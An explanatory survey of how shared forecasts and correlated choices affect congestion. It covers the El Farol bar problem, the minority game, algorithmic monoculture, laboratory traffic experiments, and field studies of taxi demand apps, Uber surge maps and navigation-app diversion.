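|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 40% | 68 min | 52 min | 61.6 min |
| 20% | 84 min | 36 min | 74.4 min |

The rational drivers gain from the others' mistake, but they can no longer correct it.

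Herding becomes harder to correct as the number of options grows. Vyas and colleagues proved that with $n$ options, herding players can't change the set of equilibria if the share of rational players is above $1 - 1/n$. With ten identical roads, that threshold is 90%. Each road should carry a tenth of the traffic, so even a small group of drivers who all choose the same road can overload it.

Herding can leave people better off than if each acted rationally. Vyas and colleagues give the example of people who share a communication channel. Each gains by transmitting at full power, but if they all do so, the interference leaves everyone with nothing. A large group that copies a lower setting can bring the total benefit close to its maximum. This only works if something leads the group to the right setting, since the group would copy full power just as readily.

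### The El Farol bar

People who face the same choice every week can learn from the past instead of reasoning about one another. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They know the attendance in past weeks but can't consult one another. Anyone who expects fewer than 60 goes, and the rest stay at home. The idea came from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays.

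In this game, a prediction fails if everyone believes it. If all 100 people expect a small turnout, they all come, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody comes. Arthur concluded that their expectations must differ.

In his computer experiments, each person received a random selection of simple prediction rules. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the same attendance as five weeks ago. Every week, each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far.

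Average attendance always settled at 60. About 60% of the rules in use predicted an attendance below 60 and 40% predicted one above it, although individual people kept changing rules. Regular cycles soon disappeared. If attendance tended to be high every third week, for example, some people noticed and stayed at home in those weeks, which removed the pattern.

An average of 60 doesn't guarantee pleasant evenings. The bar would have the same average if all 100 people came three weeks out of five and nobody came the other two. That average depends on the rules being able to predict both high and low attendance. If every rule always predicted fewer than 60 people, all 100 would come every week.

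Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all find the same rule most accurate and act on the same prediction, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. If another rule then looked more accurate, everyone would adopt it together and make it fail too. In Arthur's experiments, people all saw the same attendance figures but interpreted them differently, which kept them from all making the same choice.

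### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game. An odd number of players, $N$, each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. The players then learn which side won and choose again.

Each player has a small number, $S$, of fixed strategies. A strategy gives a choice for every possible record of the last $M$ winning sides. With a memory of two rounds, there are four possible records (AA, AB, BA and BB) and 16 possible strategies. In each round, players use whichever of their own strategies would have won most often so far.

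Tossing a coin is a natural baseline. At most 50 of 101 players can win a round. If they all toss coins, about 46 or 47 win on average, because the split is usually more uneven than 50 to 51.

Players with short memories can do worse than this. They have few different strategies to draw on, so many players have the same or very similar ones. Suppose A wins after the record AB. Every strategy that chooses A after AB gains a point, so some players switch to one of these. The next time the record is AB, many players choose A, so A is crowded and B wins. The strategies that choose B after AB then gain a point, and the crowd moves to B. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls this a "maladaptive phase", in which the players' strategies contain no information that helps predict the next winning side.

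With very long memories, there are so many possible strategies that two players rarely have similar ones. Their choices are almost independent, so they do about as well as if they were tossing coins. At intermediate memory lengths, they do better because some players follow strategies that are roughly the opposite of other players' strategies, and the two groups offset each other.

*How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* reports that players do better than they would by choosing at random when $2^{M+1} \approx NS$. The left side is roughly the number of substantially different strategies, and the right side is the total number the players hold. With 101 players and two strategies each, $NS$ is 202, so the best memory is six or seven rounds. If the number of players doubled, they would need to remember one more round to keep the same ratio of different strategies to players.

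*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measures crowding as the variance of the difference in the number of players on the two sides, divided by the total number of players. This ratio equals 1 when everyone chooses by tossing a coin. If it rises to 4, the average gap between the two sides doubles, and the average number of winners among 101 players falls to between 42 and 43.

### What correlated choices cost

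The same idea gives a formula for road traffic. Suppose $N$ drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes $20 + 80x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. Every driver is equally likely to take either road. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two drivers' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same road. Two drivers take the same road with probability $(1+r)/2$.

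If a share $x$ takes the first road, the average trip lasts

$$x(20 + 80x) + (1-x)\bigl(20 + 80(1-x)\bigr) = 60 + 160\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

To find the mean over many days, we need the variance of $x$. If we count a driver's choice as 1 for the first road and 0 for the second, its variance is $1/4$, and the covariance between two drivers' choices is $r/4$. There are $N$ drivers and $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of drivers, so

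$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\frac{N}{4} + \frac{N(N-1)\,r}{4}\right] = \frac{1 + (N-1)r}{4N}.$$

The mean travel time is therefore

$$60 + 40\,\frac{1 + (N-1)r}{N}.$$

With four drivers and no correlation, this gives 70 minutes, as in the coin-tossing equilibrium of the first example. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the same factor, $1 + (N-1)r$, for the variance of total demand on a shared resource and conclude that even a small positive correlation can make overload more likely.

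| Correlation | Chance that two drivers choose the same road | Mean time, 50 drivers | Mean time, 5,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.8 min | 60.0 min |
| 0.02 | 51% | 61.6 min | 60.8 min |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 70.6 min | 70.0 min |
| 1 | 100% | 100 min | 100 min |

Independent choices do almost no harm in a large crowd because they cancel out. Correlation prevents this, however large the crowd is. Among 5,000 drivers, a correlation of 0.02 between their choices does as much harm as pure chance does among 50, yet it would be very hard to notice by watching any two drivers.

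A shared forecast can easily cause a much larger correlation. Suppose the forecast favours each road equally often, and each driver follows it with probability $c$ and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a road. The correlation $r$ is then $c^2$. If half the drivers follow the forecast on a typical day, $r$ is 0.25 and the mean trip takes about ten minutes longer than if every driver ignored the forecast. Unlike the rational drivers in the mixed equilibrium, these drivers don't adjust for what the others will do.

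The correlation can also be slightly negative. At its lowest possible value, $-1/(N-1)$, the drivers split exactly evenly every time and the trip always takes 60 minutes. Drivers who choose independently can't achieve this, so cutting the last fraction of a minute from the trip requires some form of coordination.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

People who never see a public forecast can still make correlated choices if they consult the same model in private. This is a case of algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same model or algorithm by many decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each decision-maker alone.

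A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, and both want the best one. They hire in random order, and the second firm takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can use its own interviewer, who ranks the best applicant first 45% of the time, or a shared algorithm, which does so 50% of the time. When the best applicant isn't ranked first, they are equally likely to be ranked second or third. The interviewers' errors are independent of each other and of the algorithm's.

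| Methods | Chance of hiring the best applicant |
|---|---|
| Both firms use interviewers | 38.7% each |
| One uses the algorithm, the other an interviewer | 42.2% with the algorithm, 37.2% with the interviewer |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 37.5% each |

When two firms hire in turn, the second can see whom the first has hired. Each firm does better ranking candidates with a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both use it than when both use interviewers. If the first firm hires the wrong person, the second has a 50% chance of correcting the mistake with the same ranking and a 59% chance with an independent interviewer. Monoculture can therefore be harmful even when people don't choose at the same time.

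In the minority game, a shared model can go from helping its users to seriously handicapping them. Chong and colleagues analyse a population in which most players lean predictably towards one side, while users of a better model recognise this and usually choose the other. Suppose that, among 1,000 players, the ordinary ones choose side B 60% of the time and users of the model choose side A 80% of the time.

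If 100 players use the model, about 440 choose A and 560 choose B. Side A wins, so 80% of the users win, compared with 40% of the others. If 400 players use it, about 560 choose A and 440 choose B, so 20% of the users win, compared with 60% of the others. The model's forecast of the ordinary players is correct in both cases, but it leaves out the model's own users, who make A the more crowded side in the second case.

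The advantage disappears when a quarter of the players use the model. Chong and colleagues give the general threshold as

$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1},$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the ordinary players' probability of choosing their favoured side exceeds one half (here 0.1), and $q$ is the probability that a user of the model chooses the other side (here 0.8). A more reliable model reaches the threshold sooner. If $q$ were 0.9, the advantage would disappear at 20%, and above that level only one user in ten would win.

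Chong and colleagues also calculate that if the users could divide themselves between the sides as well as possible, they would keep an advantage over the other players at any share of users below 100%, although the advantage would shrink as more people used the model. The reversal is therefore due to the users' failure to coordinate. It doesn't require a good model, because any rule that a large enough group follows together will put most of that group on the crowded side.

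In the hiring example, neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm, so the harm can last. But in the minority game, users who abandon the model win more often as long as the share of players using it is above the threshold. If players notice their losses and can easily switch, that share should fall back to about a quarter, where the model gives no advantage.

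## Laboratory experiments with people

Whether a shared forecast causes a crowd depends partly on how far people think ahead and how quickly they learn from bad results. Experimenters can measure both in a laboratory, because they set the payoff of each option and know what every participant has seen. A few have tested forecasts, but more have tested reports of past congestion or live information that reaches people during a trip. The results seem to conflict, since information helped in some experiments, did harm in others and made no difference in several.

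### Forecasts for Chicago taxi drivers

Zhang and colleagues based their experiment on taxi drivers searching for riders at 9 a.m. in three Chicago districts, which they called West, North and East. From 2.1 million taxi trips, they estimated how many pickups each district would yield for any number of taxis searching there. Participants recruited online played the drivers. In each of 15 rounds, they saw a forecast for a different weekday, chose a district and guessed how many of several hundred drivers would go to each. They earned $2 plus 20 cents for every pickup.

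The forecast assumed that no driver would see it, so the best way to use it depended on how many others were using it. Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned each participant a level of reasoning from the cognitive hierarchy model. The level-0 drivers were simulations of real taxi drivers, based on where they had recently found riders. The experimenters told level-1 participants that nobody else would consult the display. They told level-2 participants that 40% of the other drivers would ignore it and 60% would consult it, each wrongly believing that no one else did. Level-1 participants should therefore go to West, the district with the best forecast, while level-2 participants should expect a crowd there and go to East.

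Participants saw one of four displays. The forecast was either a single set of average figures or an animation that conveyed uncertainty by showing 1,000 simulated outcomes at five per second. After each choice, all participants learned whether they had found a rider, and some also saw where the other drivers had gone, next to the forecast and their own guess.

Level-1 participants had an easy task and chose the best district more than 80% of the time, with little difference between displays. Level-2 participants chose the best district about 59% of the time when they could see how wrong the forecast had been, compared with 40% when they learned only their own result, but these estimates are very uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the extra feedback helped them predict where the other drivers would go. Their average error was about 19 with it and 27 without it, on a scale that measures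 how far drivers would have to move to match the guess.

Level-1 participants played first, against simulated drivers. Level-2 participants then played against a mix of simulated drivers and recorded level-1 choices, so no participants competed with one another in real time. To estimate the outcome for the whole fleet, Zhang and colleagues assembled crowds from these separate decisions, with 30% of drivers at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2. They repeated this 500 times for each weekday.

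The assembled crowds made between 83% and 89% of the possible pickups, with small differences between displays. Over the rounds, the share rose slightly when participants saw only their own results and fell slightly when they also saw the forecast's errors. In another version, with half the drivers at level 2, the averages for these two displays were 90% and 87%. The feedback that improved individual decisions therefore seems to have made the fleet slightly less efficient, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

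Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that better feedback helped more level-2 drivers discover that East was a better choice than crowded West. Because these drivers all reasoned in the same way, East filled up too, and drivers at both levels failed to notice that North had become the best choice.

The same feedback made the forecast look more accurate. The assembled crowds always had more taxis in West than the forecast showed and fewer in the other two districts. When more level-2 drivers chose East, both errors shrank. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 3.9 with the extra feedback and 5.7 without it, though the ranges again overlapped. A taxi company that judged its displays by forecast accuracy might therefore choose one that led to fewer pickups.

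All participants saw a forecast, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the fleet would have done better without one. Participants also didn't always reason at their assigned level. In a sample of 83 comments from level-2 participants, 13 showed that the writer had guessed or reasoned like a level-1 driver. Participants never saw the result for the whole fleet, so we don't know whether they would have switched to North after a few bad mornings in East.

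### Displays that match the behaviour they produce

In *Visualization Equilibrium*, Kayongo, Sun and colleagues looked for displays that would match what people did after seeing them. Participants played an online congestion game with two options. The experimenters varied how they presented the figures, for example as bar charts or as animated outcomes, and whether the information was public or private. They could show any figures they liked, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to use forecasts based on real taxi data.

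A display is in visualization equilibrium if the choices people make after seeing it match the choices it shows. Such a display is a fixed-point forecast, which researchers find by testing different displays on people instead of calculating their response. Kayongo and colleagues found that displaying a Nash equilibrium was not enough to bring it about.

The first taxi example shows why this can happen. Suppose the display shows the equilibrium, with 60 taxis in district A and 40 in district B. The two districts then look equally good to drivers. If they split evenly, 50 go to each and the forecast is wrong. Now suppose the display shows 55 taxis in A, which makes A look slightly better, and 55 drivers respond by going there. This forecast comes true, although a driver in B has only an 89% chance of a fare and would be certain of one in A.

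Geiger and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if every user trusts the forecast and responds to it as well as possible. Comments from Kayongo and colleagues' participants suggest that some followed the display while others tried to outguess the other users. The participants also received no feedback on the results. With feedback, drivers in B might notice after a few rounds that A was better, and the display would then stop coming true.

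### Six drivers with a record of past traffic

Drivers who know how busy each road was yesterday may treat those figures as a forecast for today. The experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* tested the effect of giving participants such figures. Noussair and Qiao (2025) describe the game in detail in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*.

Groups of six drivers chose repeatedly between two roads. Each driver on road $a$ paid one point for every driver there, and each driver on road $b$ paid two points for every driver there. At equilibrium, four drivers take road $a$ and two take road $b$, so everyone pays 4. This split also has the lowest social cost. If $n$ drivers take road $a$, the average cost is

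$$4 + \frac{(n-4)^2}{2}.$$

One driver too many or too few on road $a$ raises the average to 4.5, and two raise it to 6.

In each round, a driver earned the value of the trip, drawn at random between 6 and 16 points, minus the cost of the road. Uninformed drivers saw only their earnings, so they couldn't tell whether a poor result came from a crowded road or a low-value trip. Informed drivers also saw how many people had taken each road. Every group played 40 rounds with no informed drivers, 40 with three and 40 with six, in varying order. There were 48 groups, 36 in China and 12 in the United States.

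The average costs in the first two of these three parts were as follows:

| Informed drivers | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| All six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Full information was significantly worse than none in the first ten rounds and significantly better in the last ten. Over all 40 rounds, the difference was not statistically significant. The table leaves out the third part because groups that played it without information did unusually well, with an average cost of 4.38. They had probably learned from the 80 rounds they had already played, many of them with information.

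If six people each chose road $a$ independently with a probability of two-thirds, their average cost would be 4.67. Fully informed groups therefore did slightly worse than random choice at first, but by the end their average cost exceeded the equilibrium cost by only half as much as random choice would. Across all three parts, the two roads had equal costs in two consecutive rounds in 12% of cases for fully informed groups in the first ten rounds, and in 35% in the last ten. For groups without information, this share rose only from 15% to 18%.

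When only three of the six drivers in a group had information, it gave them no advantage at first. In the last ten rounds, they paid 4.37 on average, compared with 4.48 for the uninformed drivers.

In the last ten rounds, the benefit of full information was clearest in China, where the average cost was 4.30 with full information and 4.49 with none. In the United States, the figures were 4.48 and 4.52, and with only 12 groups, such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

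### Two explanations for the change over time

Noussair and Qiao compared their results with two kinds of learning model. In one, called EWA-lite, each driver gives each road a score and is more likely to choose a road with a higher score. Informed drivers raise the score of a road they didn't take if it would have been at least as good. They all move towards the road that would have been better last time, and they overshoot if too many of them are informed. As drivers gain experience, each round changes the scores less, and the swings between roads fade.

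In this model, uninformed drivers have to guess from their earnings how crowded the roads were, and their guesses lead too many of them to settle on road $a$. Giving drivers this information can therefore remove a lasting bias but cause temporary swings in road choice.

The number of drivers on road $a$ varied less over time when everyone was informed. Its standard deviation fell from 1.15 in the first ten rounds to 0.82 in the last ten, while without information it barely changed, from 1.09 to 1.05. But the predicted bias didn't appear, as the average number of drivers on road $a$ stayed close to four with or without information.

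The other kind, called Small Sample models, fit the data much better. In these models, drivers recall a few past rounds at random and choose the road that was better in those rounds. The models fit best with samples of two or three rounds.

Such short memories can cause an early crowd. Suppose all six drivers are informed, each relies on a sample of two past rounds, and three take each road in the first round. Those on road $a$ pay 3 and would have paid 8 on road $b$. Those on road $b$ pay 6 and would have paid 4 on road $a$. With only one past round to recall, all six drivers conclude that road $a$ is better, so they all take it in the second round and pay 6 each.

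In the third round, drivers may recall the first round, the second or both. These memories lead to different choices, and on average three drivers take each road. As the record gets longer, the drivers' samples overlap less, so they are less likely to all make the same choice. Much as in Arthur's bar, the drivers draw different conclusions from the same record.

An uninformed driver has to compare the two roads using earnings from different rounds. Trip values vary randomly by up to ten points, which can easily hide the difference in cost between the roads. Uninformed drivers are therefore less likely to move together, but they also learn more slowly.

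This accounts for the early harm better than for the later benefit. In Noussair and Qiao's simulations, information lowered costs in the last ten rounds only if drivers sampled at least 13 past rounds, far more than the two or three that fit the data. The simulations assumed that drivers sampled the same number of rounds with and without information. When Noussair and Qiao fitted the models to each condition separately, fully informed drivers seemed to sample three or four rounds and uninformed drivers only one or two. Noussair and Qiao suggest that a full record may make past results easier to use.

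The early harm also differed from the pattern of four drivers who all keep switching roads. In the first ten rounds, the more expensive road became the cheaper one by the next round in 18% of cases with full information and in 19% without any. *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a working-paper version by Noussair and Qiao (2025), likewise reports that information only mildly affected how often groups overreacted or underreacted.

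### When more information means less switching

Telling people the travel times on both roads can also make them switch roads less often. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took $6 + 2n$ units of time on the main road and $12 + 3n$ on the side road, where $n$ is the number of drivers on that road. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. In six sessions, participants learned only how long their own last trip had taken. In another six, they also learned the time on the other road.

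The average number of people on the side road was almost exactly six in both conditions, but the number still varied substantially at the end of every session. Its standard deviation was 1.78 when people knew only their own travel time and 1.67 when they knew the times on both roads. The travel-time formulas imply that these fluctuations added about 0.9 to the average travel time in the first condition and 0.8 in the second, so the extra information helped only a little.

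Knowing the travel times on both roads probably helped because people no longer had to try a road to find out how busy it was. On average, 4.8 of the 18 participants changed roads in each round when they knew only the time on their own road, compared with 4.3 when they knew both times. In every session, participants who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

Selten and colleagues classified 44% of participants as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad trip and stay after a good one. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to do the opposite because they expected a good result to attract a crowd. The other 42% had no strong tendency either way. Direct responders resemble the level-1 taxi drivers, who follow the figures, while contrary responders resemble the level-2 drivers, who try to avoid those followers. When both types are on the same road, they respond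 to a crowd in opposite ways, so they are less likely to all move at once.

In another traffic game, Ashraf, Brown and colleagues (2023) gave information to participants who had already played for some time (*Aggregate and individual effects of information in a coordination (traffic) game*). The information made people switch more but didn't change the group's total earnings or those of individuals.

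To find out why, Ashraf and colleagues ran a second study in which people faced a fixed distribution of past participants' choices, so one person's response could not affect the congestion that others faced. People with information switched roads more often, and their switches paid off better. But switching still lowered earnings overall, so they generally gained nothing. A new crowd reacting to the same information can't have cancelled out the benefit in this study, and people instead used the information too eagerly. Only those who had it from the start seemed to earn more because of it.

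People can also ignore information about others entirely. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and co-authors tested this with departure times in *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* (2008). Participants had to reach the same destination through a bottleneck, and each chose when to leave. The experimenters varied how costly delays were and how much participants learned about the number of departures at each time in earlier rounds.

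Congestion formed in every condition, and travel costs were close to those predicted by theory. Public information had no visible effect on how well people coordinated. A reinforcement learning model, in which people repeat choices that have worked well for them, described their behaviour best. People who learn this way do not use figures on other people's departures, so publishing those figures does not change how concentrated departures are.

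### Live information and the shortcut

Drivers can receive accurate information about a blocked road mid-trip and still end up worse off. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017) tested this in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* with 12 groups of 12 people. Each group played 20 rounds with live information and 20 without it, and half the groups started with the information rounds.

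The network resembles Braess's, with a shortcut that is sometimes blocked. Drivers travel from A to D through B or C. The stretches from A to C and from B to D each cost a driver as many units as there are drivers on that stretch. The stretches from A to B and from C to D always cost 10 each. A one-way shortcut from C to B costs 1 on four days out of five and 20 when there is an incident.

Without live information, drivers must choose their whole route before they leave. The shortcut has an average cost of 4.8, slightly too high to make it worth using. At equilibrium, six drivers go through B and six through C, none takes the shortcut, and each driver's total cost is 16.

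With live information, drivers who reach C know whether the shortcut is clear. This makes starting towards C more attractive, and eight drivers now do it. On a clear day, five of them take the shortcut, so nine drivers instead of six share the stretch from B to D. The four who go directly through B pay 19, and everyone else pays 18. After an incident, nobody takes the shortcut, and the four drivers who go through B pay only 14. But averaged over all days, every driver pays 18, two more than without information.

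| Total cost for 12 drivers | Without live information | With live information |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at equilibrium | 192 | 216 |
| Observed over all rounds | 210.6 | 219.2 |
| Observed in the last three rounds | 194.8 | 219.3 |

Information raised the average cost in 11 of the 12 groups. The increase over all rounds was only about 4%, rather than the predicted 12.5%, because one or two drivers in a typical round risked taking the shortcut even without information. By the last three rounds, drivers had mostly learned not to do this, and the increase was close to 13%.

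When participants had live information, the average number on each route was very close to the equilibrium, both on clear days and on days with an incident. They paid more because the equilibrium itself was worse, not because they overreacted to the information.

The total cost also varied less with information, its standard deviation falling from 24.9 to 15.5. On days with an incident, about two of the 12 drivers took the blocked shortcut without information, and almost none did with it. Information generally lowered costs on those days but raised them on clear days, which were four times as common. A traveller who cares more about avoiding a very bad trip than about the average might still prefer the information.

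### Why the results differ

Experience had opposite effects in the last experiment and in Noussair and Qiao's. On Noussair and Qiao's two roads, the equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost, so informed drivers did better as they approached it. In the network with the shortcut, drivers without information learned to avoid a risky route, while those with information remained at an inefficient equilibrium. Practice can reduce the harm from overreaction, but it can't make an inefficient equilibrium efficient. Wijayaratna and colleagues also cite Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, who concluded from experiments on the ordinary Braess paradox that learning would make it worse.

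A short experiment can therefore mislead in either direction. Full information would have looked harmful if Noussair and Qiao had stopped after ten rounds, while Wijayaratna and colleagues would have underestimated the harm if they had stopped early. Twenty rounds were enough to bring costs close to the prediction in their experiment, but Selten and colleagues' groups were still fluctuating after 200. Commuters make the same trip hundreds of times a year, but holidaymakers may face a particular choice of roads only once, so the early rounds are more relevant to them.

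The effect of information also depends on the kind of uncertainty it removes. An experiment by Lu, Gao and colleagues, as described by Wijayaratna and colleagues, also had three routes and a possible incident, but live information made trips shorter and more reliable. The benefit shrank when participants also learned what they would have gained on a route they hadn't taken. In another experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, participants learned before each trip whether the two roads were in good or bad condition. This helped when the roads' conditions were unrelated, but did harm when they were always the same. Drivers can use the warning to avoid a bad road if the other is good, but they gain much less by changing roads if both are bad.

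The value of extra information also depends on what people know without it. Selten and colleagues' participants always knew how long their own last trip had taken, so they could learn the travel time on either road by trying it. Noussair and Qiao's uninformed drivers couldn't work out the travel time from their earnings, which also depended on the random value of the trip. Full information supplied one missing figure in the first experiment and nearly all the missing figures in the second. The two experiments therefore measured the value of adding different information, even though the fully informed participants in both learned about past congestion on both roads.

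Only the taxi experiment and Kayongo and colleagues' study used forecasts. Neither compared a whole group responding to a forecast together over many rounds with a group that had no forecast. The other experiments give indirect evidence about forecasts, since people can use yesterday's traffic to predict today's. But contrary responders take the same figures as a warning that others will change roads. An explicit forecast may leave people less room to interpret the same facts in different ways.

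Group size itself seems to matter less. Ziegelmeyer and co-authors repeated their departure-time experiment with four times as many drivers, and coordination failures became no more severe. But small groups make the harm from correlated choices hard to detect, because chance alone can raise the average cost noticeably, whereas it would add almost nothing with thousands of drivers. When six people choose independently between Noussair and Qiao's roads, chance raises the average cost from 4 to 4.67. The early cost with full information was 4.72, so almost all of the loss could have arisen without shared information.

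## Evidence from taxis, roads and other services

Navigation apps and ride-hailing companies give information to millions of drivers, far more than any laboratory can. Most researchers who have measured its effect compared people who used the information with people who didn't, which can be misleading.

If half the drivers in the earlier drawbridge example know each day whether the bridge is raised, their trips average 56.2 minutes, while the other drivers' trips average 57.3. Both groups would average 56.0 minutes if nobody had the information, so it slows everyone down, even though informed drivers are 1.1 minutes faster than the rest. To find out whether a forecast helps, we need to know how it affected everyone, including those who never saw it.

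### Demand forecasts for taxi drivers

In December 2019, a technology company gave about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama free use of AI Navi, an app that forecasts demand and suggests a route from the taxi's current position. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) uses the records for an observational study of 62,309 searches for a passenger. Drivers chose when to turn the app on, and did so in 5% of searches.

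Searches with the app lasted 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.7 minutes without it, because drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared searches by the same driver, adjusting for ward, date and hour, and found that the app shortened searches by about 5%. As a check, they used the previous passenger's drop-off point, which drivers don't choose but which affects their use of the app, since they turn it on sooner in an unfamiliar place. The result was almost the same.

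The least skilled third of drivers, judged by their results in the previous two months, cut their search time by 7.4%, while the most skilled third saved almost none.

All these gains went to users, who were too few to cause a crowd. About 6% of Yokohama's 8,842 taxi drivers had the app. If the other drivers searched about as often, the app guided only around 0.3% of the city's searches. Guided taxis would rarely have met one another, and the app suggested different routes to taxis in different places.

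Kanazawa and colleagues say they can't tell what would happen if every driver adopted the app. Drivers might simply take passengers from one another. But passengers would benefit if they found taxis sooner, and shorter waits might attract more passengers.

If working hours and trip lengths stayed the same, a forecast could shorten searches for all drivers only if passengers took more taxi rides. The drivers in the study spent 58% of their working time, excluding breaks, searching for passengers. If every search became 5% shorter, each driver would complete about 3% more trips, so the city would need about 3% more rides. These could come from people who now give up waiting or from new customers. Without them, any search time the forecast saved its users would be added to other drivers' searches, however good the forecast was.

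A field trial in Singapore produced a larger estimate. Cheng, Jha and Rajendram (2018, *Taxis strike back*) recruited 361 drivers over five months, in a city with about 24,000 taxis. When drivers followed the guidance for more than 60% of a search, they found a passenger 22% sooner than in other searches.

This comparison is observational too, because the drivers chose whether to follow the guidance. It may also exaggerate the benefit. A driver who finds a passenger within two minutes has little time to ignore the guidance, so short searches may count as "followed" more often than long ones.

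Cheng and colleagues designed their system to prevent crowding. They warn that when earlier systems recommend places with high demand, there are often too many taxis in areas such as the city centre and too few in others. Their system forecasts both the demand for taxis and the supply, and every minute it calculates a personal recommendation for each driver. It also accounts for the passengers that drivers outside the system will pick up.

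In a simulation fitted to the movements of Singapore's taxis, between 5% and 100% of drivers received guidance. As the share grew, guided drivers made slightly fewer trips a day, but they always made more than unguided drivers.

The average for guided drivers can fall as guidance spreads, even while the average for the whole fleet rises. Suppose guided drivers average 20 trips a day and unguided drivers 14 when 10% of drivers have guidance, and these figures fall to 18 and 13 when 90% have it. The fleet's average still rises from 14.6 to 17.5, because most drivers are now in the group that makes more trips.

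### Uber's surge map

Uber raises fares where passengers outnumber available drivers, and shows drivers these areas on a map. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) studied a natural experiment in ten large cities, where a technical failure hid the map from some drivers but not others. They compared how the two groups' behaviour changed.

Access to the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them to areas with higher fares and raised their revenue from surge-priced trips by up to 70%. This is strong evidence that many drivers respond to the same map, as the argument about crowding assumes.

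Lu and colleagues suggest that the map also shortened waits and benefited both riders and drivers, but they inferred the effect on riders from measurements of where drivers went and what they earned.

The comparison may also overstate the gain to drivers as a whole. During the outage, drivers with the map competed with drivers who couldn't see it. If a driver with the map takes a trip that would otherwise have gone to a driver without it, the gap between two equally large groups grows by two trips, but the total number of trips stays the same.

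A surge map also differs from a plain forecast because it offers drivers more money. As drivers arrive, the shortage shrinks and the extra fare should fall, which gives others less reason to follow. Studies of surge pricing can't separate the effects of the money and the information. In *The effects of surge pricing on driver behavior in the ride‐sharing market* (2023), drivers' weekly revenue rose after a Chinese company introduced surge pricing in two cities at different times. South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* reports that part-time drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen benefited while full-time drivers earned less.

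Maps without bonuses can also help, at least in simulations. In *Heatmap-based decision support for repositioning in ride-sharing systems*, Haferkamp, Ulmer and Ehmke simulated how drivers responded to a map of New York, adjusted the map accordingly, and repeated the process. Carefully designed maps significantly reduced the number of cancelled rides. This is an effect on the whole service, but it depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

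Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, also simulated New York, but with bonuses that account for how drivers respond. Their method earned the platform 2.4% to 8.4% more profit than the best alternative they tested. They conclude that a local shortage alone doesn't justify a bonus, because the platform must also pay it to drivers who would have picked up a passenger there anyway. Profit is a poor measure of crowding, though, since a bonus map can raise profit without shortening the average wait.

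### Navigation apps and diverted traffic

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The traffic was so heavy that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Through traffic also moved onto streets not meant for it in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles, and in part of Fremont, California.

These cases are evidence of harm to particular neighbourhoods, but not of slower traffic overall, because both the diverted drivers and those who stayed on the highway may have saved time.

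Alexandre Bayen, then director of the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, used a simulation to show how diversion could also slow traffic on a freeway. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* describes the simulation, which compares what happens after an accident blocks the freeway when no drivers use routing apps and when 20% do. With apps, drivers queue to leave the freeway, and the queues at the exits add to its congestion. The side streets and their junctions fill up too.

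The article gives no total travel time for either case, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but not the size of the loss. Bayen called the effect on whole traffic systems "an open problem" and advised caution.

Théophile Cabannes, who also studied routing apps at Berkeley, and co-workers later helped develop a detailed traffic model of part of Fremont. Simulations based on it cover about 130,000 vehicles between 2 and 8 p.m. Some drivers keep to their usual routes, while app users can reroute as conditions change. Average delays were shortest when 30% to 60% of drivers used apps. Traffic flowed poorly when nobody used them and when 90% or more did. An intermediate share was also best in several of the theoretical models.

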